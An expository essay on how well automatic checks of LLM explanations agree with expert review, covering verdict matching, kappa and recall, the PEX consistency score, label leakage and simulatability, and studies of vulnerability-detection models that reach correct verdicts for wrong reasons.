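# Automated versus human checking of LLM explanations

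## What is being checked and how agreement is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often give an *explanation*, a text stating the reasons for their answer. A model that screens computer code for security holes describes the hole it reports, and a model that screens applications can state why it refused one. The quality of explanations matters because people act on them, as when a programmer repairs what the explanation points to. Experts would take too long to read them one by one, so evaluators use automatic checks, in which a program compares the explanation with the model's answer or looks up the evidence it cites, or a second language model grades the text. How far such a check can replace the expert depends on which property it tests and on how evaluators measure its agreement with experts.

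In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, a C function containing an out-of-bounds read. The function calls `strncpy`, which copies text from one place in memory to another, and this call can read past the end of the memory it should stay within. The model correctly said that the function was vulnerable, but attributed the fault to a different line, a call to `sprintf`, and praised the faulty `strncpy` call as "good practice". A developer who followed this advice would probably rewrite the `sprintf` line and leave the vulnerability in place.

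In this case, the *prediction* (the answer the model outputs), the *stated verdict* (the answer the explanation asserts or implies) and the *true label* (the correct answer for this function) are all "vulnerable". Only the reasons are wrong, so comparing the three answers does not reveal the problem. This is a case of *flawed reasoning*, which means that the explanation gives a false, unsupported or causally wrong reason, whether or not the verdict is correct.

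A model's prediction can also contradict the text of its explanation. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes explanations that identify a vulnerability step by step and then conclude that the code is safe.

### Four things that "correct" can mean

In the weakest sense, an explanation is correct if it agrees with the model's prediction. A program can test this once it has extracted the stated verdict from the text, and a reader can usually tell from the text alone. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) studies models that decide whether code meets its requirement. It separately checks whether the model's rationale supports its own yes-or-no answer and whether the rationale fits the known bug.

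The second question is whether the reasons are true. The `sprintf` explanation fails this test, although it passes the first. A program can answer the question only if it has something to compare the explanation with, such as a *reference explanation* (a trusted account of the right reasons), or if the claim is simple enough to look up, like whether a variable exists in the code. A human reader needs to know the subject and spend time on the case.

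If an explanation cites evidence, a checker can also test whether the evidence supports its claims. A program can confirm that a quoted line exists and use a trained classifier to estimate whether a passage supports a statement, while a human reader can open the passage and judge. A claim can still be false when the cited text exists and gives it some support. In the main example of Hu and colleagues, a model correctly reports a use-after-free, a bug in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. In its explanation, the model attributes the release to a function called `cache_remove` and the misuse to the next line. A comment beside the call does suggest that the function removes the whole entry, but the comment is out of date. The function only deletes a key from an index, and the actual release and misuse come several lines later.

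The remaining property is *faithfulness*, whether the explanation reflects what actually led the model to its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that a reader cannot observe faithfulness, since a reader who knew how the model decided would not need the explanation. A program can gather only indirect evidence, for instance by altering the input and checking whether the prediction changes. Researchers also study whether such tests actually measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes a framework for testing how reliable existing faithfulness metrics are.

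*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why the text alone cannot show whether a citation is faithful. A model receives two documents, answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and cites the document that says so. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have known the answer from training and then looked for a passage that agreed. The output is identical in both cases and the citation supports the answer, but the citation is faithful only in the first case.

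A faithful explanation can also be false. The `sprintf` explanation would be faithful if that line influenced the model's output, even though the line was a bad reason for it. The explanation could then help someone debug the model, but it would harm someone using it to patch the code.

Researchers use the term "faithfulness" inconsistently. Wallat and colleagues note that some use "answer faithfulness" for what is actually support by the cited document, and that others equate an explanation's correctness with its faithfulness. Readers can therefore learn little from a reported "faithfulness score" unless they know what the test did.

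### Expert review

Researchers usually judge an automatic check against *expert review*, in which people qualified in the subject read and grade the explanations. A careful review has a rubric (written instructions on what to grade and how), at least two readers who work independently, and a way to settle their disagreements. Hu and colleagues had two security experts audit each response for whether the verdict and the type of vulnerability were right, whether any outside knowledge it cited was accurate, and how far the reasoning was based on the code the model was given.

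Lu and colleagues reviewed 400 explanations. They labelled 40 together to work out their guidelines, labelled the other 360 independently, and then discussed their disagreements, with a third senior author deciding the edge cases. They rightly excluded the first 40 when they computed agreement, because they had already resolved their differences on those by labelling them together.

The rubric also determines what counts as a flaw. For *T-FIX*, a benchmark for explanations in medicine, psychology and cosmology, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) worked with ten specialists to list the features an expert would rely on. An explanation that predicts sepsis from the patient's demeanor might contain no false statement and still score badly, because clinicians give far more weight to signs such as age and temperature. To validate their automatic scoring, they had two annotators review each of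 35 examples. The annotators were machine learning doctoral students trained by the specialists, so this check relied on expert judgment only indirectly. Qualified experts also make mistakes and disagree, so their grades can serve as a reference but not as ground truth.

### Recall, false alarms and kappa

As an invented example, suppose experts have graded 1,000 explanations and found 300 flawed. An evaluator runs a check called a *verdict match* on the same explanations. It flags any explanation whose stated verdict differs from the prediction and passes the rest. The check flags 50 explanations, 40 of which the experts had found flawed.

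| Invented example | Experts: flawed | Experts: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Check passes | 260 | 690 | 950 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of flawed explanations that the check flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound explanations that it flags:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{flawed and flagged}}{\text{all flawed}} = \frac{40}{300} \approx 13\%$$

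$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{sound and flagged}}{\text{all sound}} = \frac{10}{700} \approx 1.4\%$$

*Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. *Raw agreement* is the share of all explanations on which the check and the experts concur:

$$p_o = \frac{40 + 690}{1000} = 73\%$$

A check can agree with experts on 73% of explanations and still be little better than no check. Of the 730 agreements in 1,000 explanations, 690 are sound explanations that the check passed. A check that flagged nothing would agree with the experts on all 700 sound explanations and score 70%, only three percentage points lower. The check also does little for a person who reads only the explanations that passed, because 260 of those 950 are flawed, or 27%, compared with 30% before checking.

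A much better check can have the same raw agreement as this one. For example, a second invented check flags 390 explanations, 210 of them flawed. Its recall is 70%, but it also wrongly flags 180 explanations, 26% of the sound ones, which is a real drawback. Its raw agreement is (210 + 520) / 1000, again 73%.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance, if the check and the experts each kept their own rate of flagging but handed out their flags at random:

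$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In the first example, the check flags 5% of the explanations and the experts fault 30%, so by chance both would object to 0.05 × 0.30 of them and both would accept 0.95 × 0.70, a total of 0.68. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the second check, kappa is about 0.41.

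A 5% flag rate is reasonable for a verdict match. *SMARTER* (2025) presents a framework for detecting toxic text and explaining the decision. It reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged over 96% of explanations consistent with the predicted label, so a verdict match would have had few cases to flag.

Raw agreement also rises when flaws become rarer, even if the check gets no better. If the recall and false alarm rate stay the same as in the first example but only 50 of the 1,000 explanations are flawed, agreement rises to 94% while kappa stays at about 0.17. A similar effect appears in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), which compares how 7,763 failures fall into stages for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Raw agreement was 95.1%, but kappa was only 0.29, because about 96% of the failures on both sides belonged to a single stage and chance alone would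 have given 93.0% agreement.

Kappa has its own problems with lopsided data. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on the extraction of legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a case where two annotators gave almost every item a 4 or a 5. When ratings vary so little, kappa can be low even though the annotators hardly disagree, an effect known as the kappa paradox. On one dimension both gave every item a 5, so kappa was undefined because its formula reduced to zero divided by zero. The study's preferred measure for such data is Gwet's AC2, an agreement measure designed to withstand the skew.

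Published comparisons of raw agreement and kappa also need careful reading. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 *LLM judges* (models that grade other models' answers) on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. An agreement of 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. A drop that large more likely comes from the treatment of ties than from the correction for chance. Their agreement figure leaves out the comparisons that the human called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. They describe the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) as balanced, which would put chance agreement near one third, so correcting for chance alone would lower the figure only to about 0.78.

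Kappa also counts a missed flaw and a false alarm as equally bad, though few users would. Recall and the false alarm rate are more informative for judging a check, and kappa is best read alongside them.

### Single explanations and rankings of systems

Everything so far concerns agreement on single explanations, or *item-level* agreement. Evaluators often also want to know which of several models explains best. To measure *system-level* agreement, they average a check's scores for each model, rank the models, and compare the ranking with one that humans produced. A common measure is Kendall's tau, which takes the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for fully reversed ones.

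A check can be good at judging single explanations and bad at ranking models, or the reverse. A ranking depends on how a judge's errors are spread across systems, whereas item-level scores only count the errors, as Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) point out in *JuStRank*, a benchmark of how well LLM judges rank systems. Suppose the invented verdict match is applied to model A, which gives flawed explanations 30% of the time, and model B, which does so 20% of the time. With the same recall and false alarm rate on both, the check flags 5.0% of A's explanations and 3.8% of B's. It ranks the two correctly but misses most of the flaws in each. If B's flawed explanations contradicted its predictions more openly, raising recall on B to 25%, the check would flag 6.1% of B's explanations and wrongly rank B below A, even though it had become more accurate on single explanations.

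Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both levels of agreement on the same data. Five LLM judges re-judged 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. Item by item, every judge agreed poorly with the human votes, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.30. Their rankings of the nine systems ranged from close to the human ranking to barely related to it, with tau between 0.17 and 0.89. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so each of the two best judges reversed about two pairs and the worst about fifteen. One of the two best had a kappa of only 0.27, so its verdicts would be good enough for choosing a system but too unreliable for a person who has to act on a single case.

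Some of that low item-level agreement may come from the reference votes themselves. Each comparison had one user's vote, and Han and Kim could not separate the judges' bias from noise in the votes. Averaging over many votes evens out such noise in a ranking, but a single item has only one vote. This is one reason to have at least two experts grade each explanation before anyone scores a check against those grades.

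## Matching the stated verdict to the prediction

To run a verdict match, an evaluator extracts the answer stated in each explanation, compares it with the recorded prediction, and counts the mismatches. If a model outputs "refuse" for a loan application but its explanation concludes that the applicant is a good risk, the evaluator counts one mismatch. The check requires neither the true label nor lending expertise, so an evaluator can apply it to every explanation a system produces. Comparing the two labels is trivial, and most errors occur earlier, when a program has to extract a single answer from a paragraph of prose.

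### Three ways to extract a verdict

The easiest way to match the stated verdict to the prediction is to fix the output format. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *MentalLaMA*, had ChatGPT explain the labels of 105,000 samples from ten mental-health datasets, mostly social media posts. Each output gave the label, then the word "Reasoning:", then the explanation, so a program could split the text there.

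The label before the marker is the prediction, and the explanation after it may support a different verdict. An evaluator who extracts that label and compares it with the recorded prediction is comparing the prediction with itself, so every well-formed output passes. A useful pattern has to search the explanation itself, for instance for a closing phrase like "therefore the code is", but simple searches fail on phrases like "not vulnerable" and "would be vulnerable if". Models also depart from the format, and Yang and colleagues found that some, especially those trained to follow instructions, answered too irregularly for rules to determine the label.

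Instead, for each dataset they trained MentalBERT, a small language model specialised in mental-health text, as a classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone, without the post. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines how often the classifier is right when it assigns a label with the share of that label's cases it finds. On ChatGPT explanations outside the training data, F1 was above 93.5% for all ten datasets. On 350 expert-written explanations, it was above 94% for nine datasets and 86.6% for the other.

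Yang and colleagues concluded that the explanations were highly consistent with their labels. That seems right, but the result is weaker than it sounds because their prompts had told ChatGPT which label to explain. A classifier also learns whatever wording accompanies a label. If every explanation of "depression" gave the same mistaken reason, the classifier could use that mistake as a cue and still score well. Three doctoral students in quantitative psychology rated 200 of the explanations from 0 to 3. Most scored above 2.5 for consistency. Most scored above 2 for reliability, which still leaves room for minor misinformation or wrong reasoning.

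An LLM can do the same job without training. In *XG-NID*, Farrukh, Wali and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to classify network traffic as benign or as a type of attack, and Meta's Llama 3 to explain the result. To evaluate the explanations, they gave each one to GPT-4o without the true label and asked it to pick the most likely attack from a list. An LLM handles irregular wording far better than a pattern does, but it also uses its own knowledge. If an explanation mentions thousands of packets arriving within milliseconds, the LLM can guess a flooding attack even if the explanation never mentions one, so the extracted verdict is partly the LLM's own.

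Farrukh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's guess with the true label rather than with the detector's prediction. Suppose the traffic is really a reconnaissance scan, but the detector predicts a flooding attack and the explanation describes a flooding attack. This explanation would pass a check against the prediction but fail a check against the true label. An explanation that described a scan would fail the first check, because it contradicts the detector, and pass the second. Their score therefore mixes the quality of the explanations with the accuracy of the detector. It was lowest on the dataset where the detector also did worst. They suggest that uncertain classifications lead to less distinguishable explanations, but explanations that accurately described wrong predictions would also lower the score.

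### False alarms

Extraction errors matter most when real contradictions are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 explanations contradict a yes-or-no prediction, and the extractor misreads 5% of all explanations, turning a yes into a no or the reverse. It correctly flags 19 of the 20 contradictions, but it also flags 49 of the 980 consistent explanations, so 72% of the 68 reported mismatches are false. The raw count would give a contradiction rate of 6.8%, when the real rate is 2%.

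Such errors cluster where the labels overlap. The dataset on which the MentalBERT classifier did worst covers the causes of stress and has separate labels for "School" and "Work" and for "Family" and "Social Relation". An explanation about a student's job could fairly support either "School" or "Work". Where several labels can apply, the evaluator can record every label the explanation supports and count a mismatch only if the prediction is not among them. However, an explanation that mentions every label will then always pass.

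Hedged answers cause similar trouble. "Safe, unless the caller passes an unterminated string" is a reasonable answer about a C function, but an extractor that must return "safe" or "vulnerable" has to drop half of it. It is better to allow a third outcome, "no clear verdict", and report its rate separately, because a hedged explanation may well be unhelpful but does not contradict the prediction.

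A flag is therefore a reason to read the explanation, since it may reflect a real contradiction or a failure of the extractor. Some explanations contain no contradiction but would support the opposite answer equally well. A check that forces each text into one label will pass or flag these more or less by chance.

### Measuring support for the opposite answer

*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) introduces a measure for this problem called prediction-explanation consistency (PEX). In one example, GPT-4 cited a hotel review's very positive language both when asked to explain why the review was truthful and when asked to explain why it was deceptive. Each explanation sounds plausible alone, but the reason they share doesn't support one answer over the other.

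PEX builds on the *weight of evidence*, a statistical measure of how far a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over its negation. For a question $q$, a prediction $a$, the opposite answer $\neg a$ and an explanation $e$, the score is

$$C(e) = \log\frac{P(e \mid q, a)}{P(e \mid q, \neg a)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the model would write this explanation when asked to justify $a$, and the denominator is the probability that it would write the same explanation when asked to justify $\neg a$. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole explanation. If the explanation is equally probable for both answers, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0.

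Probabilities of whole texts are hard to estimate well and depend on length, so Zhao and Daumé rearranged the formula. By Bayes' rule, $P(e \mid q, a)$ equals $P(a \mid q, e)\,P(e \mid q)\,/\,P(a \mid q)$. In the ratio the term $P(e \mid q)$ cancels, which leaves

$$C'(e) = \log\frac{P(a \mid q, e)}{P(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \log\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(\neg a \mid q)}$$

This version needs only the probabilities of the two answers. The evaluator asks the model whether the review is truthful or deceptive and records the probability of each word, then asks again with the explanation added under the heading "Analysis". The score is the change in the log-odds of the original prediction. In theory both formulas give the same number, but a language model's answers to different prompts don't necessarily follow Bayes' rule, so in practice the second formula is a substitute for the first.

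In an invented example, the model gives "truthful" a probability of 0.80 before seeing any explanation, so the log-odds are ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39.

| Explanation | Probability of "truthful" afterwards | New log-odds | PEX score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 3.89 | 2.51 |
| B | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.62 | −0.77 |

Following earlier work on the weight of evidence, Zhao and Daumé count scores above 2 as consistent and scores below 0 as inconsistent. Explanation A is consistent, and B falls in between. Explanation C is inconsistent because it lowers the probability the model assigns to the answer it is meant to support. "Truthful" is still the model's most likely answer after C, so C would pass a verdict match that used this model as the reader.

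Zhao and Daumé applied the measure to hotel and product reviews with three fairly small open models. The models barely beat guessing at first, so the researchers fine-tuned them on labelled reviews until they reached F1 scores of about 93% to 94%. Most of the explanations then scored below 0 (85.6% for Mistral, 75.4% for Llama 2 and 61.7% for Yi-1.5).

Those surprising rates call for some caution. A model that starts out very confident has little room to become more so. If an explanation moves the probability from 0.99 to 0.97, the score is −1.12, even though the explanation may be sensible and the drop may only reflect the unfamiliar prompt. The scores also depend on the prompt's wording. Zhao and Daumé scored the same explanations with three different wordings and describe the scores as relatively robust, but for Mistral the Kendall correlation between two of the wordings was only about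 0.27. At that level, switching between the two wordings reverses which explanation scores as more consistent in more than a third of pairs. PEX is probably more trustworthy for comparing large groups of explanations than for rejecting a single one.

They also used the score for training. For each review and prediction, they sampled 80 explanations and ranked them by PEX. They then used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer explanations from the top of the ranking to those from the bottom. Average scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points, depending on the model and dataset, but Mistral's average on the hotel reviews stayed below zero. Even its best sampled explanations had averaged −2.1, so the training had few good examples to work from.

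The model could have learned to raise its score without making its explanations more useful. To test this, Zhao and Daumé trained a second model, the student, to imitate the first model's predictions from 10 or 20 examples with explanations. The student then predicted the first model's answers on new reviews without seeing any explanations. Students that learned from the model's explanations after PEX training scored 1.5 to 9.7 F1 points higher than students that learned from its earlier explanations. The later explanations evidently contained more useful information, at least on these two tasks. PEX requires access to a model's output probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and Zhao and Daumé tested it only on questions with two possible answers.

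### Explanations that repeat the label

The explanation "This function is vulnerable because it contains a vulnerability" passes every check described so far. Its stated verdict matches the prediction, a classifier or an LLM can easily recover the label from it, and it would probably get a high PEX score. As with the `sprintf` explanation, the verdict match doesn't depend on the reasons given.

*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) proposes three requirements for any measure of consistency between an explanation and a predicted label. The first is that the bare label must receive the highest score, because nothing can be more consistent with a label than the label itself. Even a perfect consistency measure would therefore rank an empty restatement of the label above every real explanation.

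*Label leakage* occurs when an explanation gives away the answer. This is a particular problem for tests of *simulatability*, which measure how well a human or machine observer can predict a model's output with the help of its explanation. An observer who reads "the answer is B" will predict B without learning why the model chose it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that human-written explanations leak the label about 85% of the time in a dataset of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time in one on whether a sentence follows from another. They do not consider leakage a fault, because a good explanation usually mentions its conclusion, but tests need to measure what else the explanation contributes.

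Their remedy uses a small language model as the observer and has it predict the output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking. The evaluator computes the benefit of the explanation separately for leaking and non-leaking cases and averages the two figures:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{LAS}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

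Each term is the observer's accuracy with the input and explanation minus its accuracy with the input alone. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and accuracy rises from 70% to 100% on those but falls from 60% to 50% on the other 10. The plain average gain is 26 points, which comes from the leaking explanations. The adjusted score is (30 − 10) / 2, or 10 points. It gives the 10 non-leaking explanations as much weight as the other 90, so it is noisy when few explanations are non-leaking.

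The correction can reverse the verdict on a system. For one model that Hase and colleagues tested on the sentence task, the observer predicted 93.7% of the outputs correctly with the explanations, but the adjusted score was −15.8 points. The explanations that did not leak tended to mislead the observer.

To test whether a small model can substitute for a human observer, three of the researchers did the observer's task themselves on 600 cases. They agreed with the model about leakage in 78% of them (kappa of about 0.50). Most of the disagreements were leaks that the model had missed. Of 214 explanations it classed as non-leaking, the researchers judged that 87 gave the answer away, so the "non-leaking" half of the score includes many explanations that leak. The researchers also collected quality ratings from crowd workers. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked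 the label, and the adjusted score did not correlate well with the ratings. Asking untrained people to rate explanations therefore does not easily solve the problem.

The adjusted score also fails when every explanation leaks, because one of the two groups is then empty. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, tried instead to measure only the information an explanation adds beyond the input and the label. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tested REV on true-or-false questions and found that a sentence merely stating the answer still scored higher (0.147) than relevant facts supplied by humans (−0.038).

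RORA, their own method, uses a small model to find the words that reveal the label, generates versions of the explanation with those words changed, and trains the evaluating model to ignore them. It scored the human-supplied facts at 0.115 and the bare answer at 0.038. Appending the answer to the facts raised their score only to 0.119, compared with a rise from 0.121 to 0.673 without these steps.

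Using a modern LLM as the observer adds another difficulty, because it may not need the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs a task description and the names of the possible classes, but no explanation. On several datasets, the LLMs still predicted more than 70% of another model's outputs. That model had got half of the test cases wrong, so an observer that always gave the correct answer would have scored 50%. To score above 70%, the LLMs must have shared at least 40% of the model's errors.

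An evaluator can try to prevent this by replacing class names with neutral ones such as "Class 0". Poché and colleagues then added a deliberately empty method that explains each prediction by naming its class, so that "Class 0" comes with the explanation "surgeon". It outscored every other concept-based method they tested, roughly as one would expect from Chan and colleagues' first requirement. They recommend including this baseline in any comparison that hides class names, because a method that cannot beat it may only be revealing the label. Their observers were models of up to 15 billion parameters without step-by-step reasoning, and larger models may make better use of explanations.

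Another solution is to ask the observer about a different case. In the method of Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the observer sees a question and the model's answer to it, and has to predict the model's answer to a similar question, for example about a patient who differs in age. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. Repeating the original label is now worthless, since the observer already has it. The score, called normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

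$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they add 9 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 30%. Mayne and colleagues found scores between 11% and 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly from medical, business and census data. Hong and Roth (2026) made a similar comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, with both human participants and LLMs as observers.

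The explanations helped on average, but Mayne and colleagues found that about 6% to 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five observer models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were exchanged, it chose to swerve. The first explanation agreed with the choice it accompanied, so a check for matching verdicts would have passed it.

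## Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

Checking only whether verdicts match misses explanations that give a wrong reason for a correct verdict, such as the `sprintf` explanation. To count these cases, someone has to establish the right reason for each verdict and compare the explanation with it.

Security researchers took up the problem early. In 2023, Ullah and colleagues built SecLLMHolmes, a framework that grades both a model's security verdict and its reasons. *To Err is Machine* (2024) examined the reasoning errors models make when looking for vulnerabilities. Lu and colleagues then set out to measure how often models reach a correct verdict but give the wrong cause.

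### Comparing root causes

The researchers started from about 5,000 publicly recorded vulnerabilities with public fixes. For each one, GPT-5 read the official record, the code change that fixed it and the developers' discussion, then wrote a *root cause*, a short account linking the condition that triggers the vulnerability to the operation that goes wrong. GPT-5 marked 94 cases as unresolved. Two of the researchers reviewed these independently (inter-rater kappa 0.76), settled 14 and discarded the other 80.

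The experiment used only causes that people had checked, from the 14 settled cases and 100 others drawn at random. For those 100, the two researchers worked out the cause themselves without seeing GPT-5's version, and they agreed with it every time. This is reassuring, but the researchers and GPT-5 had both seen the repair, which shows roughly where the fault was, and the models under test had not.

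Each of the 114 vulnerabilities had two code samples, one from before the repair and one from after, for a total of 228. Ten models, ranging from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, judged every sample under two prompts. The basic prompt supplied the code and its surrounding context, and the guided prompt also named the type of vulnerability to look for. This produced 4,560 outputs, each with a verdict and a root cause.

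GPT-5 then compared each root cause with the reference. It recorded a mismatch if the explanation gave a different cause, pointed to the wrong variable or function, left out an essential causal link or was too general to be useful. The `sprintf` explanation is a mismatch because it identifies the wrong call as the cause. GPT-5 did not grade every intermediate step. Its labels agreed with those of human reviewers about 95% of the time on a balanced sample.

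Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 had a mismatched root cause, or 30.3%. Lu and colleagues also report 2,846 mismatches overall, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Root cause matches | Root cause does not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict correct | 1,669 | 725 | 2,394 |
| Verdict wrong | 45 | 2,121 | 2,166 |
| Total | 1,714 | 2,846 | 4,560 |

An evaluator who knew the true labels and rejected every wrong verdict would have caught 2,121 of the 2,846 mismatches, a recall of 75%. Recall is that high only because the models got just 52.5% of the verdicts right, on a set where always answering "vulnerable" would have scored 50%. When a model is more accurate, a larger share of its flawed explanations come with correct verdicts, and this check can't find those.

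The low accuracy also affects how to read the 30.3%, because some of the correct verdicts must have been lucky guesses, and a model that guesses still has to give a reason. The rate was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% with the guided prompt, which reveals part of the answer. Grok-4, a stronger model, had an only slightly lower rate of 30.5% with the basic prompt.

The 30.3% also combines results for vulnerable and repaired code. Repaired code no longer has a root cause to find, and Lu and colleagues accept a correct "not vulnerable" verdict in their reasoning score whatever reasons the model gives. The rate is therefore probably higher on vulnerable code alone. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable functions but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%, so at least seven in eight of its correct "vulnerable" verdicts had the wrong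 reason.

Lu and colleagues also looked at each vulnerable function together with its repaired version. Even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs. They conclude that a model which has identified a vulnerability fails to understand the repair more than 70% of the time. This doesn't follow, because the failed pairs include those in which the model never understood the vulnerability.

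A model that identifies the right root cause may not do so again after superficial changes to the code. A separate experiment used 100 small synthetic programs, altered to look different but behave the same, for instance by renaming variables and inserting code that never runs. The lines containing the fault stayed the same. The reasoning F1 score, which counts a vulnerability as found only if the root cause is also right, fell on average across the ten models from 53.5% to 26.8% with the basic prompt and from 62.0% to 47.5% with the guided prompt. A reviewer who approves an explanation of one version therefore learns little about how the model would explain the same bug in a differently written version.

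All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer systems may do better. In an exploratory test, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which can fetch other files from the project, reached reasoning F1 scores of 78% and 81%, compared with about 29% to 50% for the leading models in the main experiment. The comparison is loose, but extra context seems to help.

### How the reasoning fails

To find out what was going wrong, Lu and colleagues used the 400 outputs they had reviewed by hand, half of them matches and half mismatches. The two reviewers had agreed closely (kappa 0.85). From the flawed explanations, they derived 12 failure modes in four groups:

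| Group | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Focus | Analyses code that has nothing to do with the vulnerability |
| Code comprehension | Loses track of a value, misjudges which branch runs, or misunderstands the logic within a function or between functions |
| Logic | Ignores evidence against its conclusion, takes a superficial feature for the cause, starts from a false assumption, or contradicts itself |
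| Generation | Invents variables or calls, builds a far-fetched attack from weak clues, or pads the text with boilerplate |

The `sprintf` explanation probably belongs in the logic group. Programmers consider `sprintf` risky because it writes without a length limit, while `strncpy` takes a limit and is considered safer. The model's explanation follows this general view, but in this function the `strncpy` call read too far.

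GPT-5 then sorted all 2,846 mismatches into the 12 modes, with a kappa of 0.72 against the human coding. Errors of comprehension and logic were the most common in every model. DeepSeek-V3, for example, ignored contrary evidence, such as an existing safety check, in 109 explanations. Fabrication was rarer. Grok-4 made up facts about the code in 21 cases. Most of these explanations misread real code, so they would pass a program that only checks whether the variables and lines they mention exist.

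These counts cover all mismatches, about three quarters of which came with a wrong verdict, so the mix of errors behind correct verdicts could be different. The errors also tend to occur together. A model that misidentifies which branch runs may build an otherwise sensible argument on that mistake, and a reviewer then has to decide whether to record one error or two.

### Checking every claim

Hu and colleagues had their two experts look at more than the root cause. The experts read the explanations that four recent models gave for 64 pairs of functions, each pair consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. All 64 vulnerabilities were use-after-free bugs, and the models saw only an extract of each project's code. The audit produced these figures:

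| Model | Correct verdicts | Vulnerable functions for which it named the right type | Pairs with both versions called vulnerable | Responses with unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 16% | 44% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 13% | 33% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 46% | 3% | 58% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 13% | 42% | 34% |

The second column of figures gives a rough idea of how often a correct verdict had the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 called 49% of the repaired functions vulnerable and was right about the other 51%. Its overall accuracy was 60%, so it must have flagged about 69% of the vulnerable functions. It named the right type for only 16% of the vulnerable functions, so about 77% of its correct "vulnerable" verdicts came with a different type or none. The same figure is about 77% for GPT-5.6-sol, 80% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 95% for Gemma.

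These percentages are an upper estimate of flawed reasoning, because one fault can fit several descriptions. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged a Linux kernel function and cited a known vulnerability, CVE-2019-6974. They count the citation as an error because, they say, that vulnerability is a reference-counting defect and not a use-after-free. But the public record describes it as a reference-counting mistake in the same function that leads to a use-after-free. The model made a clearer mistake when it also called the repaired version vulnerable.

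The abstract of the paper gives a much simpler figure, that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The audit's table doesn't support it. Two ranges in the text look related, but they count other things:

- **55% to 61%** is the share of claims about outside knowledge, such as known vulnerabilities or bug reports, that were false. The table gives only the 61%, for Claude Sonnet 5, which cited outside knowledge in 44% of its responses. GPT-5.5 did so in 2% and the other two models never did.
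- **19% to 34%** is the share of responses with claims that nobody could verify from the code supplied. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 5 called a function safe because, by kernel convention, its caller always passes a valid argument. That may be true, but the extract did not show it.

Neither range is limited to correct verdicts, and the two don't add up to 60%. Even if every response that cited outside knowledge contained a false claim, and none of those responses also contained an unverifiable one, only about 37% of all responses would have either problem. The 60% may rest on parts of the audit that the table leaves out, but until someone shows how, the separate figures are safer to use. The paper's general point has better support from its automated audit, VERA, which found reasoning errors about equally often behind correct and incorrect verdicts.

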